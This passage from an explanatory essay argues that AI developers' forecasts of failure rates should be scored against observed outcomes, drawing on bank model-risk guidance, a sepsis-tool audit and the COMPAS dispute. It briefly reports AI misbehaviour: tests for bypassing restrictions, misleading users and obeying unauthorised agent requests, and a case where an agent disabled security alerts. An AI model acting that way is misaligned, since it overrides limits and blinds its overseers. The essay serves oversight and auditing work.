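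The guidance also recommends outcomes analysis for assessing expert judgement when a forecast depends heavily on it. This is the part most relevant to AI risk models, whose estimates of uplift come mainly from experts. Those experts may have no record of attacks to compare their estimates with, but they could at least forecast the results of planned trials.

Under current guidance, outcomes analysis is sound practice for banks, not a legal requirement. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of forecasting models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. As with the FDA, the effort expected depends on how important the model is. A bank may do little more than monitor a minor forecasting model, while one that affects large portfolios needs thorough review.

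The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use these systems. For now, banks have more detailed advice on validating loan forecasts than on validating forecasts of what their chatbots will tell customers.

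Banks can also validate their forecasts more easily because they make thousands of similar loans and learn within a few years which borrowers failed to repay. An AI developer may release only a few models a year, each different from the last. But it can measure the production rates of common failures within weeks, so this difficulty applies mainly to rare and severe harms.

### Why outsiders should check

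Even an honest team has reasons to find its own forecasting model accurate. To counter this, the Federal Reserve calls for "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine the model critically. They need enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the organisation to get them fixed.

An outside check can find that a tool predicts less accurately than its developer reported. Epic, which makes software for patient records, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the tool on about 38,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. The tool missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised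 an alert for 18% of all patients.

The study covered one hospital system, and the tool may have worked better elsewhere. But the researchers did not need Epic's cooperation, because the hospital had both the predictions and the patients' records and could compare them even though the tool's design was secret. With a chatbot, usually only the developer has the forecast and the logs.

Independent checkers also need to agree in advance on what counts as a failure. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. The two sides were using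 different definitions of fairness, and more data would not have settled which was right. An AI developer and an auditor could similarly disagree about whether a forecast succeeded if one looked at the average error and the other at the worst.

According to Future of Life Institute (2025), the EU's code requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators assess their AI models. Developers are exempt if a model is comparable to one known to be safe, or if they can't find evaluators after a reasonable effort. After release, they must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards.

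This access lets outsiders repeat a developer's tests and look for failures the developer missed. But the code does not list conversation logs or rates measured in production among the things they must receive. Without those, an evaluator could confirm that an AI model fails on 2% of a set of prompts but could not tell whether the forecast for real use was right. Outsiders can use public collections of conversations, such as WildChat, to make their own forecasts, but not to get the outcomes needed to check them.

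### What developers publish

OpenAI's study of the GPT-5 series is the fullest public comparison of such forecasts with outcomes. OpenAI's later system cards also contain forecasts, but the company judged that it could not fairly score those for GPT-5.5, and it compared its GPT-5.6 forecast for coding agents with use by its own employees.

OpenAI says its GPT-6.2 system cards report tests for five kinds of failure, including bypassing restrictions, misleading users and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. Such tests can show whether a known problem has improved or worsened. To turn a score into a forecast that others can check, OpenAI would also have to state how often it expects the failure to occur in use.

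OpenAI also publishes individual cases of misbehaviour. In one, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include security alerts and disabled them. Outsiders can examine such a case and question OpenAI's explanation, but to score a forecast they would also need to know how many similar tasks the agents carried out.

Anthropic plans parallel lines of argument in its 2026 Risk Report. Readers can judge whether these arguments are convincing, but can later score them against what happened only where they include a rate, an event or a date. The same is true of any safety document that concludes a risk is "low".

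Even test results are often hard to interpret. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one measure of harmful behaviour reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials. An older example shows why both matter. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, but it had sampled five replies to each prompt. If one bad reply was enough to count a prompt as a failure, the failure rate per reply could have been anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. Users receive replies one at a time, so the rate per reply is the one to compare with the rate in production.

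Developers have several reasons for not publishing more. Conversation logs contain private information about users. Companies also treat details of their AI models and data as trade secrets, and Vadlamani and colleagues observe that competition has made them less open. The EU's code protects commercially confidential information and asks developers to publish only summaries of their safety reports, and only where necessary.

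These are good reasons to withhold logs and technical details, but weaker reasons to withhold the results of a comparison. Scoring a forecast takes only the forecast rate, the observed rate, the number of replies and a description of the grader. OpenAI has already published such figures without revealing anyone's conversations. Similarly, the Federal Reserve says that a company selling a forecasting model to a bank may keep its code and data secret, but the bank should still compare the model's forecasts with what happens.

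A developer that considers its failure rates too sensitive to publish could publish only the factor by which each forecast was wrong and whether it was too high or too low. A reader told that a forecast was too low by a factor of 1.8 could not tell whether the observed rate was 2 or 200 per 100,000. Readers would have to trust the calculation unless the developer gave at least one outside auditor access to its production data to check the forecast and observed rates.

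Changes in measurement are a more technical obstacle, but a developer can plan for them. When it replaces a grader or a filter, it can run the old version for one more release on a sample of the new AI model's traffic. This takes some computing time but keeps the last forecast comparable with its outcome. The developer would have to save the old software and instructions before the release, because it may be unable to reconstruct them afterwards.
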